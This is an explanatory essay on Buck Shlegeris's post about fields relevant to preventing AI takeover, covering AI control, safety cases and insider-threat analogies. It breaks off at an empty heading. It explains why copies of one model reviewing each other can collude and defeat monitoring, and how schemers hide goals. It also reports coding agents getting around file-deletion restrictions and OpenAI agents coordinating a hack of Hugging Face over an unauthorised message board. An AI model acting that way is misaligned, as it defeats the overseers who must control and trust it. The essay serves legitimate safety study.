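# Buck Shlegeris's "Fields that I reference when thinking about AI takeover prevention"

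## What does the post say, and what problem was it written for?

In *Fields that I reference when thinking about AI takeover prevention*, Buck Shlegeris lists six fields, from the prevention of employee fraud to the history of coups, that he draws on in his work on the risks of advanced AI. He gives his opinion of how well each field's comparison with AI holds, and for most he recommends something to read. He published the list on 13 August 2024 on the blog of Redwood Research, the nonprofit he runs, and on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked sites where researchers publicly debate AI risk. Its subtitle is "Is AI takeover like a nuclear meltdown? A coup? A plane crash?" People already work to prevent each of these disasters, but his favourite comparison is with a dishonest employee who has a company login.

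Shlegeris has a degree in computer science from the Australian National University. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and has been at Redwood since mid-2021, according to his staff page, Redwood Research's *Buck Shlegeris*. Redwood Research studies what could happen if powerful AI systems "purposefully act against the interests of their developers" and of human institutions more broadly. It works with governments and advises AI companies, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Shlegeris's job is therefore to devise protections against AI systems, and his list comes from looking to other professions for help.

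### Takeover, misalignment, scheming and control

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain power over people against those people's will and keep it. Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, described this more concretely in a lecture published in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). In his version, AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

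Policy documents more often use the term "loss of control", which is broader than "AI takeover". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report distinguishes a passive version, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their control weakens. Shlegeris is concerned with the active version, in which AI systems work to undermine human control.

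The worry about AI takeover rests on misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. This can happen without anyone writing a bad goal into the system, because developers shape AI systems by rewarding some behaviour over other behaviour, and they can end up rewarding the wrong thing. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human judges that they were correct, but no better at being correct. A system can also learn the wrong thing from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

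Anyone watching the agent with the coin can see its fault, whereas a scheming AI hides its misaligned goals from its developers while it works towards them. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of incidents outside the laboratory, defines scheming in almost the same way, as "covert misalignment". Its examples include coding agents that got around restrictions on deleting files, which led to the loss of important files. The stakes in those cases were low, but the difficulty for developers is general. Ordinary testing finds visible faults, and a scheming system has a reason to behave well while someone is watching.

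Much safety research tries to give AI systems the right goals. AI control develops safety measures that should hold even if that has failed and the AI is trying to defeat them. Shlegeris names it as his particular focus and writes that "we assume our models are trying to subvert our safety measures". Redwood presents itself as the organisation that introduced the research area, which Bengio and colleagues still called "nascent" in February 2026.

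The assumption of hostility is a rule for planning. A bank may require two signatures on every large withdrawal so that its money doesn't depend on its staff's honesty, even if it suspects no one of theft. Similarly, a developer who can't tell a loyal AI system from a scheming one can apply safeguards that would stop a schemer. If the system is loyal, the developer loses only some time and convenience.

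Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a loss of control, which help to place AI control among other approaches. The system must have the necessary capabilities, it must have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the access and opportunity to do damage. AI control assumes the harmful propensity and works mostly on access and opportunity, which banks and nuclear plants can also limit for their own staff.

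Shlegeris is thinking especially of internal deployment, a company's use of its own AI systems for its own work. A later paper, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), explains why that setting is dangerous. If a company hands much of its AI research to misaligned AI agents, they could sabotage the tests of the next system, so that the company fails to notice that this system is misaligned too. The company would then put the new, more capable system to work on research with too few safeguards. The paper calls this loop a "misalignment cycle". No AI system has to escape for the loop to begin, because the agents already work inside the company.

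Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. According to Bengio and colleagues, some find catastrophic outcomes implausible, either because they think AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think human extinction is a realistic possibility. Bengio and colleagues themselves concluded in February 2026 that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable a loss of control.

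Later that year, Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated a case in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days. By November, Christiano was speaking of a high risk of takeover within three years, and of roughly even odds if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could. Shlegeris, writing two years before the hack, gave no probability. He asked what to do about the risk, which is worth asking even if the odds are far lower than Christiano's.

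Christiano said his numbers are subjective because there is no quantitative model and no "reference class", meaning a set of similar past events from which to work out a rate. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past AI takeovers to count. This is much of the reason for a list like Shlegeris's. Without past takeovers to study, a researcher has to reason from other kinds of cases and try to keep track of how those cases differ from AI takeover.

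The assumption of hostility also narrows the search. Accidental hazards don't change in response to safeguards, but a human opponent can study a safeguard and adapt. A burglar, unlike an earthquake, looks for a building's weakest wall and returns with a different plan after the owner changes the locks. An AI system that is trying to get past its developers' protections could adapt in the same way. Five of the six fields on the list therefore deal with human opponents. The exception is safety engineering, which is on the list because of the other half of the problem.

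### Design and evaluation

Shlegeris divides his work into two tasks and judges the fields by what they offer to each. The first is designing safeguards, which means finding techniques that are both affordable and effective. The second is evaluating them, which means deciding which safeguards to adopt and whether a given set is robust enough.

Bank tellers, one of Shlegeris's examples of people an employer might worry about, illustrate the difference. Tellers need access to customers' accounts to do their jobs, and a few may be tempted to steal. Suppose the bank requires a colleague's approval for any transfer above a certain sum. Making that rule is design, and it involves a compromise, because a very low limit would prevent most theft but also hold up most ordinary transactions.

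Then a board member asks whether the limit is enough. Evaluating this is harder than it looks. Last year's losses are a poor guide, since they include only the thefts that the bank discovered. The bank could hire people to try to steal from it, which is called red-teaming. If they succeeded, the board would know that the limit is inadequate, but it would learn much less if they failed. As Bengio and colleagues point out about red-teaming in AI, finding no problems does not mean that the risk is low, particularly when the testers had little access or few resources. Alternatively, the bank could write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The bank would have to say which kinds of theft it had considered, why the limit deals with each, and what it was assuming without evidence.

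A field can be good at one of these tasks and weak at the other. For example, it may have developed useful safeguards over decades of bad experience without working out how to show that they suffice. Because Shlegeris treats the tasks separately, he can strongly recommend a field for one and hardly recommend it for the other.

### The six verdicts

In the order of the post, his opinions are these:

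1. Insider threats, meaning harm by people who misuse access that an organisation gave them: this is the closest single analogy to AI control and has a lot to contribute to design, but he thinks it has no systematic way of judging whether safeguards suffice.
2. Computer security: it bears directly on AI risk, because a catastrophe would probably involve an AI exploiting security flaws, yet he thinks its usual way of reasoning fits the takeover problem poorly.
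3. Adversarial risk analysis, his name for security planning with game theory (the mathematics of situations in which each side's best move depends on the other's): it is probably the closest to AI control in method, though the case for its algorithms is somewhat weaker with AI, where defenders know less about their opponent.
4. Safety engineering, the discipline that keeps planes in the air and chemical plants from exploding: it probably takes the most methodical approach of any field to arguing that a system is very unlikely to fail unacceptably, but he disagrees with colleagues who consider it the most relevant analogy.
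5. Physical security, such as the guarding of nuclear power plants: it deals with real adversaries in a simpler setting than computer security, and he guesses that it will not be very useful because it lacks a general method to adopt.
6. Human power structures, including the history of war and of coups: his reading here affects his views on when one group can control another, but it taught him little about specific control techniques.

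Shlegeris's verdicts on the two tasks show a pattern that he does not spell out. He expects work on insider threats to help most with design, but as he understands it, people in that field check their safeguards with improvised checklists, common sense and a little red-teaming. He finds the most careful evaluation in safety engineering, where for the most part nobody is trying to make the system fail. An engineer can argue from how often a valve has failed in the past, because a valve does not choose when to fail. The same argument would be very weak for a scheming AI, since a successful schemer would also have a record of good behaviour.

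Two other fields on the list nearly close the gap. Adversarial risk analysis assumes an intelligent opponent and quantifies costs and risks, but Shlegeris knows of nobody who has used it to argue that they had met a safety obligation. Physical security includes serious tests against capable adversaries, such as the mock attacks that inspectors stage against guards at American nuclear plants, but he finds no procedure there that would carry over to a different kind of system. On his account, a company that wants to show its safeguards would hold against a hostile AI has no profession to copy. It would have to take safeguards from one field and standards of argument from another, and check for itself that they still work in combination.

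### One researcher's reading notes

The post offers Shlegeris's opinions and book recommendations, with no experiment or systematic search of the literature. Shlegeris is open about the gaps in his knowledge. He writes that he does not know much about physical security beyond some US Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulations, and he thanks a colleague, Charlie Griffin, for pointing out adversarial risk analysis to him. One of the safety engineering books he recommends is a book he enjoyed "skimming". He also uses the words "my understanding is" to qualify his remark that computer security has no very unified way of assessing a system, apart from red-teaming.

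His claims therefore differ in reliability. He writes about the AI half of each comparison from his daily work. When he says that a technique from another field could transfer, he usually explains the technique, so readers can judge for themselves. His claims about what a field lacks are the weakest, because a person can read several good books about a profession and still miss its literature on the exact topic in question. The pattern described above depends heavily on such claims, especially the claim that work on insider threats has no systematic evaluation.

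Shlegeris judges every field by how close it is to AI control, the approach his organisation introduced. Someone drafting regulations, or trying to train AI systems to have better goals, could rank the same six fields differently. The history of power comes last here because it offers developers few techniques, but a reader who wanted to know how governments lose control of their armies would probably start with it.

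## Why does the post rank insider threats first, and where does the comparison fail?

A payroll clerk who adds an invented employee to the payroll and keeps the wages is an insider threat because she uses a login the company gave her, whereas an outsider threat, such as a thief abroad, has to break into the company's network. Redwood Research's later *What's worse, spies or schemers?* compares human spies with scheming AIs and counts both as insiders. *I’m Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on personnel security, defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting legitimate access, and adds that the definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person".

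### What an AI worker shares with an employee

Shlegeris's post on Redwood Research's blog gives four similarities between an employee who poses an insider threat and an AI that writes code or runs experiments inside the company that built it.

A company chooses what its employees and its AIs can access. A bank decides which accounts a teller can open, and a developer decides which files, machines and tools its AI can use. More access makes both the employee and the AI more productive and more dangerous. The AI is the simpler case because it can reach only what is connected to its computer network, while an employee could also carry out a hard drive.

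A developer can also easily log what an AI does at all times, just as many employers log what their staff do on work computers. This leaves a scheming AI with fewer ways to cause harm.

The company can also change any step in a procedure that gives a dishonest person an easy opportunity. Shlegeris expects developers to learn most from other people's experience here.

The last similarity is that insiders and scheming AIs both have a lot to lose if they are caught. An outsider blocked by a website can open another account and try again, perhaps hundreds of times. An insider who gets caught loses her access and may face prosecution, so she has to be careful from the start. Shlegeris compares a scheming AI to the insider because the AI would be much worse off once its developer knew what it was doing.

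This last similarity is weaker than the others. An employee has a salary and her freedom to lose, whatever her plans are. An AI has neither, so the fear of discovery can restrain it only if it has plans that depend on keeping its access. One commenter on a later post by Shlegeris observed that current AI agents have nothing to gain or lose by how they behave. This matters less for the AI that Shlegeris worries about, a schemer that hides its goals because it has something to protect. An AI that does damage on impulse would be harder to deter but easier to notice.

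### Narrow access, broken glass and a second signature

The post's main example of redesigned work comes from Google. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) is a 555-page book in which a group of Google engineers published the company's security advice, and Shlegeris calls it the best he has read on the subject. It covers far more than insiders, and he points readers to chapter 5, *Design for Least Privilege*. There, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues ask readers to imagine that they wanted to harm their own organisation, and to consider what they could do and whether anyone would notice. Their remedy is least privilege, the principle that every person and program should have only the access a task requires.

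An engineer who has to change a setting on a web server traditionally logs in to the machine and types commands. The same login would let her shut the server down permanently, replace its software or read any data the server can read. Barrett and colleagues recommend a small administrative interface instead, which accepts only a few fixed requests. In one version of their example, it can only accept a new settings file, check it and restart the server. A malicious engineer could still send a harmful file, but she couldn't use the connection for anything else.

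The narrow interface also leaves better records. A log of the exact file an engineer sent is close to a full account of what she did, but if a log records only that she opened a session on a server, nobody can tell what she did there.

Systems eventually break in ways that the interface's designers did not foresee. The breakglass mechanism, named after fire alarms behind a pane of glass, lets engineers respond to such emergencies by bypassing the normal authorisation system completely. Barrett and colleagues recommend letting very few people use it, monitoring every use, and in some cases allowing it only from particular rooms with extra physical security. At Google, the engineer's own team usually reviews these events, for example at its weekly meeting. Teammates know the work well enough to notice when someone keeps opening a resource she doesn't need. They may also notice that everyone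 keeps using breakglass for the same chore, which means the ordinary interface needs a safe way to do it.

Examining only a few unusual commands appeals to Shlegeris largely because it lets a company's engineers keep working. They would get very little done if the company examined every command closely.

One form of close examination is multi-party authorisation, which requires a second person to approve a sensitive action before it takes effect. A thief then needs an accomplice or has to disguise the theft well enough to pass review. Approval means more when the interface is narrow, because the second person can see exactly what she is approving. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may not feel able to refuse her manager's request, especially when the manager is standing at her desk. They suggest independent audits of some approvals and say the system has little value if nobody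 can refuse. An AI reviewer is unlikely to be afraid of the manager, but it could approve a harmful action because it is colluding with the AI that requested it.

### Many copies, one motive

Most of the differences that Shlegeris lists between an AI and an employee favour the developer. Employees can prepare in private, by talking to each other or looking things up on their own computers at home, but an AI can't. A developer can stage opportunities for an AI to misbehave far more often and more convincingly than an employer could for staff, because the AI has so little access to the outside world to check what is real. The developer can also train it quickly to follow a new procedure, without complaint, and can use one AI to check another. Shlegeris admits that this last point is hardly a difference in principle, since a bank could use AI to check its tellers, but he knows of no insider-threat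 work that does so in the way he has in mind.

AI developers also have an advantage in evaluation, which Shlegeris considers a weakness of the insider-threat field. A developer may be able to train a copy of its AI to hide flaws in code, measure how often it succeeds, and so put a rough limit on what the AI could do in real use, whereas a bank can't train its tellers to embezzle to find out how good they would be at it. A safety case needs this kind of evidence, which the insider-threat field can't easily supply. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes many practices for managing human insiders as having "little solid basis in evidence". This supports his low opinion of the field's evaluation, although it concerns managing staff more than engineering computer systems.

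Two differences make the developer's job harder. People usually understand what might tempt a colleague to steal, but they know much less about an AI's possible motives and strategies. More seriously, AI workers may all have the same motive.

Shlegeris uses code review to show where the comparison fails. Some companies pick the reviewer of a sensitive change at random, so that a dishonest programmer can't choose a friend. This works well when spies are rare, and he thinks it very unlikely that 90% of the staff at a large technology company are spies. But a company's AI workers may be copies of a single model. If that model is a schemer, the programmer and any reviewer the company picks are probably on the same side.

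Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest reviewer catches a deliberately bad change 80% of the time, while a dishonest one always lets it through. If 1% of the staff are spies, a randomly chosen reviewer catches the change about 79% of the time (0.99 × 0.8), so the spies lower the detection rate by less than one percentage point.

If AI copies do the reviewing instead, with a 90% chance that all of them collude and a 10% chance that all are honest, one reviewer catches the change 8% of the time (0.1 × 0.8). With three reviewers, at least one catches it more than 99% of the time if the copies are honest, but the overall chance is still just under 10%. Adding more copies can't raise it above 10%, because that is the chance that they are honest.

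| Number of reviewers | 1% of human staff are spies | Each reviewer separately has a 90% chance of being dishonest | 90% chance that all AI reviewers collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 99% | 22% | 10% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 57% | 10% |

The middle column describes an extremely corrupt company, but more reviewers still help a lot there because sooner or later one will be honest. If the reviewers are copies of one AI, there may be no honest one. The last column is also optimistic, because it assumes that honest reviewers make mistakes independently, while copies of one model would tend to miss the same things. A commenter on Shlegeris's later post gave the example of an accountant and an electrician, who would struggle to agree on a scheme to enrich themselves at a client's expense, but would find it much easier if they shared one brain and only pretended to be two people.

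The developer needs a reviewer whose motives are separate from the AI's. This could be a person or what Shlegeris calls a trusted model, which is an AI the developer is confident isn't scheming, usually because it is less capable. A weaker reviewer will miss more bad changes, but on the numbers above, one that caught only 30% of them would still catch three times as many as any number of suspect copies.

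A shared motive can also help the developer. A developer that catches one copy scheming has reason to suspect all of them, whereas a company that catches one spy learns little about the rest of its staff. If each bad change has an independent 1% chance of being caught and the copies make 500 attempts, the chance of catching at least one is over 99%. This is reassuring about sabotage that takes many small acts, but much less so about harm that takes only one.

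*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents coordinated the hack of Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. This does not by itself show a plan to take over, but it is evidence against simply assuming that a second AI will stop the first. The hack also went on for days, which suggests that being able to watch an AI is of limited use unless someone looks in time.

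### Why computer security comes lower

Shlegeris gives computer security a separate entry and rates it less favourably as a way of thinking about takeover, even though limited interfaces and second signatures are ordinary security engineering. He doesn't doubt its practical importance, although he thinks people somewhat overemphasise stories in which an AI exploits a security flaw, compared with those in which it misuses access it already has. AI companies will also have plenty of security problems that no misaligned AI caused.

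His example is SQL injection, one of the best-known flaws in websites. Many sites keep their data in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. A carelessly written site builds a command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed, such as a name in a search box. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead, the database may run it as though the site's owner had written it. The pasting code and the database each work as intended, and the flaw comes from combining them. Once an engineer has found it, she can explain exactly what happened and fix it.

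Shlegeris thinks most of the risk from misaligned AI doesn't come from bad connections between sound components. When a strange string of characters makes a model misbehave, for example, nobody can point to such a connection. For the purposes of managing risk, he writes, an AI deployment has "vastly fewer moving parts" than an ordinary computer system, but people understand those parts far less. Theoretical computer security assumes a clever opponent, as he wants, but it relies on mathematical guarantees, and almost nothing about today's AI systems comes with one.

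The remark about fewer parts confused two readers on LessWrong. One asked why AI doesn't have more parts than other systems, or about as many, if each of a large model's enormous number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) counts as a part. Shlegeris replied that he was talking about the level at which people reason. Thinking of an AI as made of parts doesn't help much when planning safeguards, so people end up thinking about whole models, and there are few of those. Similarly, he said, every practical problem is in some sense about the laws of physics, but how much people use that fact varies greatly. The other reader found this answer clarifying.

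The reply narrows the claim to what people can currently explain, so the claim would weaken if researchers learned to predict a model's behaviour from its internal workings. The claim also fits a company with a handful of AI systems better than one with a thousand agents sending each other messages. With that many agents, unexpected interactions become a worry again, and the habits of computer security may be more useful than the post suggests.

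Shlegeris kept this ranking in a February 2025 talk to security specialists, *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care* (Shlegeris, 2025). He went through most of the same fields and called the prevention of insider threats "by far the most relevant single field". He also described it as a branch of computer security, which suggests that the distinction between the post's first two entries is partly a matter of labelling.

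### An insider's access and an outsider's numbers

In June 2025, Shlegeris published a short post about a mistake he believed AI companies were making. It begins by describing two ways a large internet company protects itself. The company relies on fixed, automatic rules to guard against its users. For example, nothing a user types into a new Facebook post should ever reveal a stranger's private messages, even if no employee is watching. There are far too many users for any other method, and they need only a few kinds of access.

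Engineers need much more access than users, because they write and repair the system. Rules as rigid as those for users would stop them from working, so companies have colleagues review their code and approve their sensitive commands. Companies can afford this labour because they have far fewer engineers than users. Engineers also can't keep testing the defences as an anonymous outsider can, because the company may fire them after the first attempt.

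Shlegeris argues that AI workers combine the difficulties of guarding against engineers and guarding against users. They will need broad access, as engineers do, and they will outnumber the people guarding against them, as users do. In an interview with the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he imagines perhaps 100,000 AIs running in parallel inside a company, each about 15 times as fast as a human. Together they would do the work of 1.5 million people, and no company has enough reviewers to read all of it.

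According to the June post, security staff at AI companies often fail to anticipate this. They talk about building small, locked-down systems for the AIs to use, which amounts to treating the AIs as outsiders. Shlegeris guesses that AIs confined this way could not do their jobs, but he isn't sure, and he says it seems very important to find out.

Several commenters who know company IT thought Shlegeris was wrong, or at least that he was describing a problem their profession already handles. One, a former systems administrator, said that a large enough company ideally divides power even among its administrators, so that those who run most of the systems can't alter the logs of what they did, and those who control the logs have little other access. He proposed a similar boundary between the machines an AI runs on and the tools it uses, so that anything crossing it would prompt an investigation.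 Another commenter guessed that a company could get at least 80% of the benefit of an AI while giving it no more than 20% of the access, and wanted the AI to ask when it needed more.

A third argued that human jobs are broad partly because people won't tolerate very narrow ones. A person who had to repeat one step a thousand times, and ask permission each time, would quit. An AI could do this with little delay, so a company could split the work into far narrower roles than any employee would accept.

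Others doubted that companies would bother to restrict AIs this way, because an AI with wide access that handles a whole task is cheaper to build and probably works better. The reply was that human programmers would also work faster with unlimited access, but most software companies still don't give it to them.

The disagreement is mostly about how much access useful work requires, which probably varies with the work. Updating the settings on a web server is a narrow, repetitive task, and a narrow interface suits it. Research is harder to specify in advance. Barrett and colleagues strongly favor least privilege, but they also see real benefits in letting engineers read code widely, because people learn from it and fix things outside their usual roles. One commenter suspected that the answer depends on whether short-lived AIs with limited memory can do most tasks, or whether much of the value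 requires AIs that remember their work for as long as an employee does.

Even if narrow roles proved practical, they would also fail to prevent some of the most dangerous acts, because an AI could commit them within its proper role. An AI whose only permission is to propose changes to the code that trains or tests the next model can still propose a harmful one. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* predicts that one misaligned system would lead to another by this route. Someone has to review the change, and if the reviewer is a copy of the AI that wrote it, separate permissions won't make their motives differ. One of the commenters who favoured separate roles conceded this limitation, expecting ordinary corporate caution to fall short against a strong misaligned AI.

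## What do game theory, safety engineering, physical security and the history of power add?

When a company's AIs produce more work than its trusted reviewers can read, the company has to choose what to check. Similarly, the police at Los Angeles International Airport had too few officers to watch every terminal. In 2007 they began using a program that planned their patrols with game theory. Shlegeris cites the airport as an example of adversarial risk analysis, the field whose methods he thinks are probably closest to those of AI control.

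### Randomised patrols

The program, ARMOR, chose which roads into the airport would have checkpoints and which routes the dog teams would take through the terminals. It drew its schedules at random, because anyone who watched the airport for a few weeks could have found the gaps in a fixed schedule. It also took the differences between terminals into account, because treating them all alike would have put as much effort into protecting the least important as the most important. The researchers behind it write in *AI for Social Impact* (2020) that, as far as they know, nobody had used game theory in day-to-day security before.

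Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other sees it before responding. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) sets out the usual assumption that the attacker learns the odds of meeting a guard at each target, but not where the guards are that day, and then makes the best possible choice.

Suppose there is one guard and two targets, worth 10 and 5 to an attacker, who gains nothing if the guard is there. If the guard always stands at the first target, the attacker can take the second and gain 5. If the guard spends a share *p* of the time at the first target, the attacker gains 10 × (1 − *p*) on average by attacking it and 5 × *p* by attacking the second. The guard should make these amounts equal, because otherwise spending more time at whichever target offers more would reduce the attacker's gain. They are equal when *p* is 2/3, and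 the attacker can then expect about 3.3 from either target instead of 5.

Other agencies took up the method for much larger problems. The Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on passenger flights, began using a program of this kind in 2009, and the Coast Guard adopted one for patrols in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and other ports, according to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016). Researchers also tried the method on security inside airports and on fare dodging in the Los Angeles Metro.

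Shlegeris thinks such algorithms suit problems with many variables but few surprises. Planners know roughly how long a ship takes to travel between two places and how likely it is to catch a criminal who comes near. The hard part is making a schedule that meets every ship's constraints and that criminals can't exploit, and computers are good at that.

It is harder to establish how well the schedules work, because attacks on airports are too rare for anyone to measure ARMOR's effect on them. *AI for Social Impact* reports that the Los Angeles police seized significantly more guns and drugs after adopting it, but that is weak evidence about terrorists, who may plan more carefully than smugglers. *Human-Agent Decision-making* describes experiments in which defenders did better when their model allowed for attackers who reason imperfectly. Researchers can study the mistakes people tend to make,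 but they have much less evidence about the mistakes a scheming AI would make.

### When the defender doesn't know the attacker

For this reason Shlegeris thinks the case for these algorithms is somewhat weaker in AI safety, where developers know less about their opponent's capabilities and strategies. In the game with two targets, a guard who doesn't know that the second target is worth 10 to the attacker might spend only a third of the time there, which lets the attacker expect 6.7. An even split would have limited this to 5.

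| Guard's time at the first target | Attacker's best expected gain if the second target is worth 5 | Attacker's best expected gain if the second target is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 5 | 10 |
| Two-thirds | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Half | 5 | 5 |

Adversarial risk analysis is a method for dealing with this kind of uncertainty. David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks proposed it in 2009 as an alternative to standard game theory, which commonly assumes that the players know a great deal about each other. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) calls that assumption "frequently unrealistic". Shlegeris uses the term "adversarial risk analysis" more broadly than specialists do. Researchers who work on patrol schedules usually call their subject security games, as *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (2018) notes.

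An analyst using the narrower method analyses the problem only from the defender's side. She estimates how likely the opponent is to have various goals, resources and ways of reasoning. From these estimates she works out how likely each attack is, then picks the defence with the best expected result. She doesn't look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own.

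In the example, suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the second target is worth 5 to the attacker and a 20% chance that it is worth 10. With the two-thirds schedule, she gives away 4 on average (0.8 × 3.3 + 0.2 × 6.7), less than the 5 she would give away with an even split. She should switch to the even split only if she thinks 10 is the more likely value.

Some versions of security games can handle this too, because they allow for several types of attacker. Adversarial risk analysis goes further by letting the analyst doubt that the attacker plans carefully. Suppose she is sure the targets are worth 10 and 5, but thinks there is a 50% chance that the attacker will simply go for the more valuable one without studying the guard. Her best plan is to keep the guard at the more valuable target all the time, which loses 2.5 on average, but 5 if the attacker turns out to be careful.

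This danger is greater with AI, because the calculation depends on accurate beliefs about the opponent, and a developer has little basis for estimating how likely a new model is to reason in one way or another. AI control handles this by assuming a hostile and capable opponent. In the table, the nearest equivalent is the even split, which limits the loss to 5 whichever value is correct. This caution has a downside if the opponent is weaker than the developer feared, and adversarial risk analysis could at least help to estimate how large that downside is.

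*Insider threat modeling* (2019) applies the method to employees who betray their employer, a problem close to Shlegeris's favourite analogy, and lists earlier applications to piracy, counter-terrorism and cybersecurity. But the method isn't a ready-made tool. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) reports that its authors knew of no general-purpose algorithm for the kind of model they studied.

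### Safety cases

A good schedule makes the best use of one guard, but it doesn't show that one guard is enough. Safety engineers address that sort of question with a safety case. The aerospace, nuclear and chemical industries have used safety cases for decades, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In Britain, safety cases became much more widely known after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. A public inquiry recommended requiring the operators of offshore platforms to submit safety cases, and the government made this law.

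A safety case divides a broad claim into smaller ones that evidence can support. To argue that a chemical tank won't burst, an engineer might claim that the relief valve opens at the right pressure, that an alarm sounds if it doesn't, and that the staff have time to respond. Test records could support the first two claims and a timed drill the third. A critic can then challenge a particular claim, for example by pointing out that the drill took place only on the day shift.

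Shlegeris admires safety engineers' care. He mentions their advice on writing a safety case that engineers can update as the system changes, which would suit AI developers because they change their systems constantly. He also recommends *What Went Wrong*, a long collection of very short accounts of accidents. But he doesn't consider safety engineering the most relevant analogy, because most of the hazards it deals with don't involve an adversary, and he worries a great deal about failures that an adversary causes. Its central problem is also managing complexity in systems with many parts, while he expects AI systems to have little clear structure that humans designed.

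The first objection counts more against borrowing the field's evidence than against borrowing its form of argument, because a safety case can include a hostile AI among the hazards. Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases for models that might work against their developers. Its researchers think they probably can't give a mathematical guarantee, so they aim for a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe. They say a full version could run to hundreds of pages. It is still uncertain whether anyone can find good enough evidence for one.

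The easiest safety case to make avoids the question of whether the AI is hostile. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a developer could use tests for dangerous capabilities to argue that a current system isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. For a more capable system, the developer would have to argue that its safeguards work or that the system won't use its capabilities to cause such harm. Shlegeris's objection matters most here, because a scheming AI has a reason to make both claims look true.

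Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed an approach that answers part of the second objection. She treats accidents as failures of control, in which the person or device that should have kept a process within safe limits gave the wrong command or none. An analyst first lists the losses an organisation can't accept, then maps who or what controls each part of the system, from the machines up to the managers and regulators. At an AI company, the map would include permissions, reviewers, logs and the people who can order a shutdown. People set up all of these controls, even if nobody designed the inside of the model.

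Leveson and William Young later extended the approach to security. They advise planners to start from the losses they want to prevent rather than a list of possible attackers, since an organisation has more control over its own system than over its enemies. The field therefore addresses adversaries more than Shlegeris's summary suggests. A developer would still have to show that each control would hold against an AI looking for a way around it.

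### OpenAI's proposal and Redwood's doubts

Two years after Shlegeris's post, OpenAI proposed something close to a safety case for training its most advanced models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for desired behaviour. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is a challenge, because new complexity emerges as models become more capable. This difficulty is related to Shlegeris's second objection.

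OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, company procedures and the investigation of incidents. For example, OpenAI wants staff to record dissenting views and senior leaders to approve training runs. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines do not cover models already deployed. They therefore exclude internal deployment, Shlegeris's main concern.

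In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought that following the full list would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it was, but would not amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He was also uneasy about relying on a list of risks. A company can take every precaution on a list without showing that the precautions are enough, which a safety case must do. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases as a process and that models had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release.

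Redwood Research's 2025 post *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* had already questioned whether companies should focus their public reporting on safety cases. It recommends a report that gathers the significant evidence for and against catastrophic risk at a company. The report would cover incidents, broken commitments, the views of relevant employees and any risks that the company lacks the evidence to rule out. Independent experts would review it, including anything the company wanted to redact before publication.

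The post's main worry is how writing a safety case would affect researchers. Those whose job is to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't, and they would be under pressure to make the company look good. The company also probably wouldn't stop if they failed to produce a convincing argument.

The post also presents a serious counterargument. Evidence about AI risk is likely to be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for the most awkward kinds. That lack of evidence is a reason to pause if developers have to prove safety, but seems like permission to continue if critics have to prove danger. Redwood agrees that the burden should be on developers, but expects them to respond with bad safety cases, and doubts that their weakness would provoke strong action.

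The two proposals are compatible, because OpenAI describes a condition for continuing to train a model and Redwood discusses what outsiders should see. Redwood suggests that a company could include a safety case in its risk report for others to criticise. But if Redwood is right about the incentives, OpenAI's internal safety cases will also need critics with the power to stop a training run.

### Nuclear guards and mock attacks

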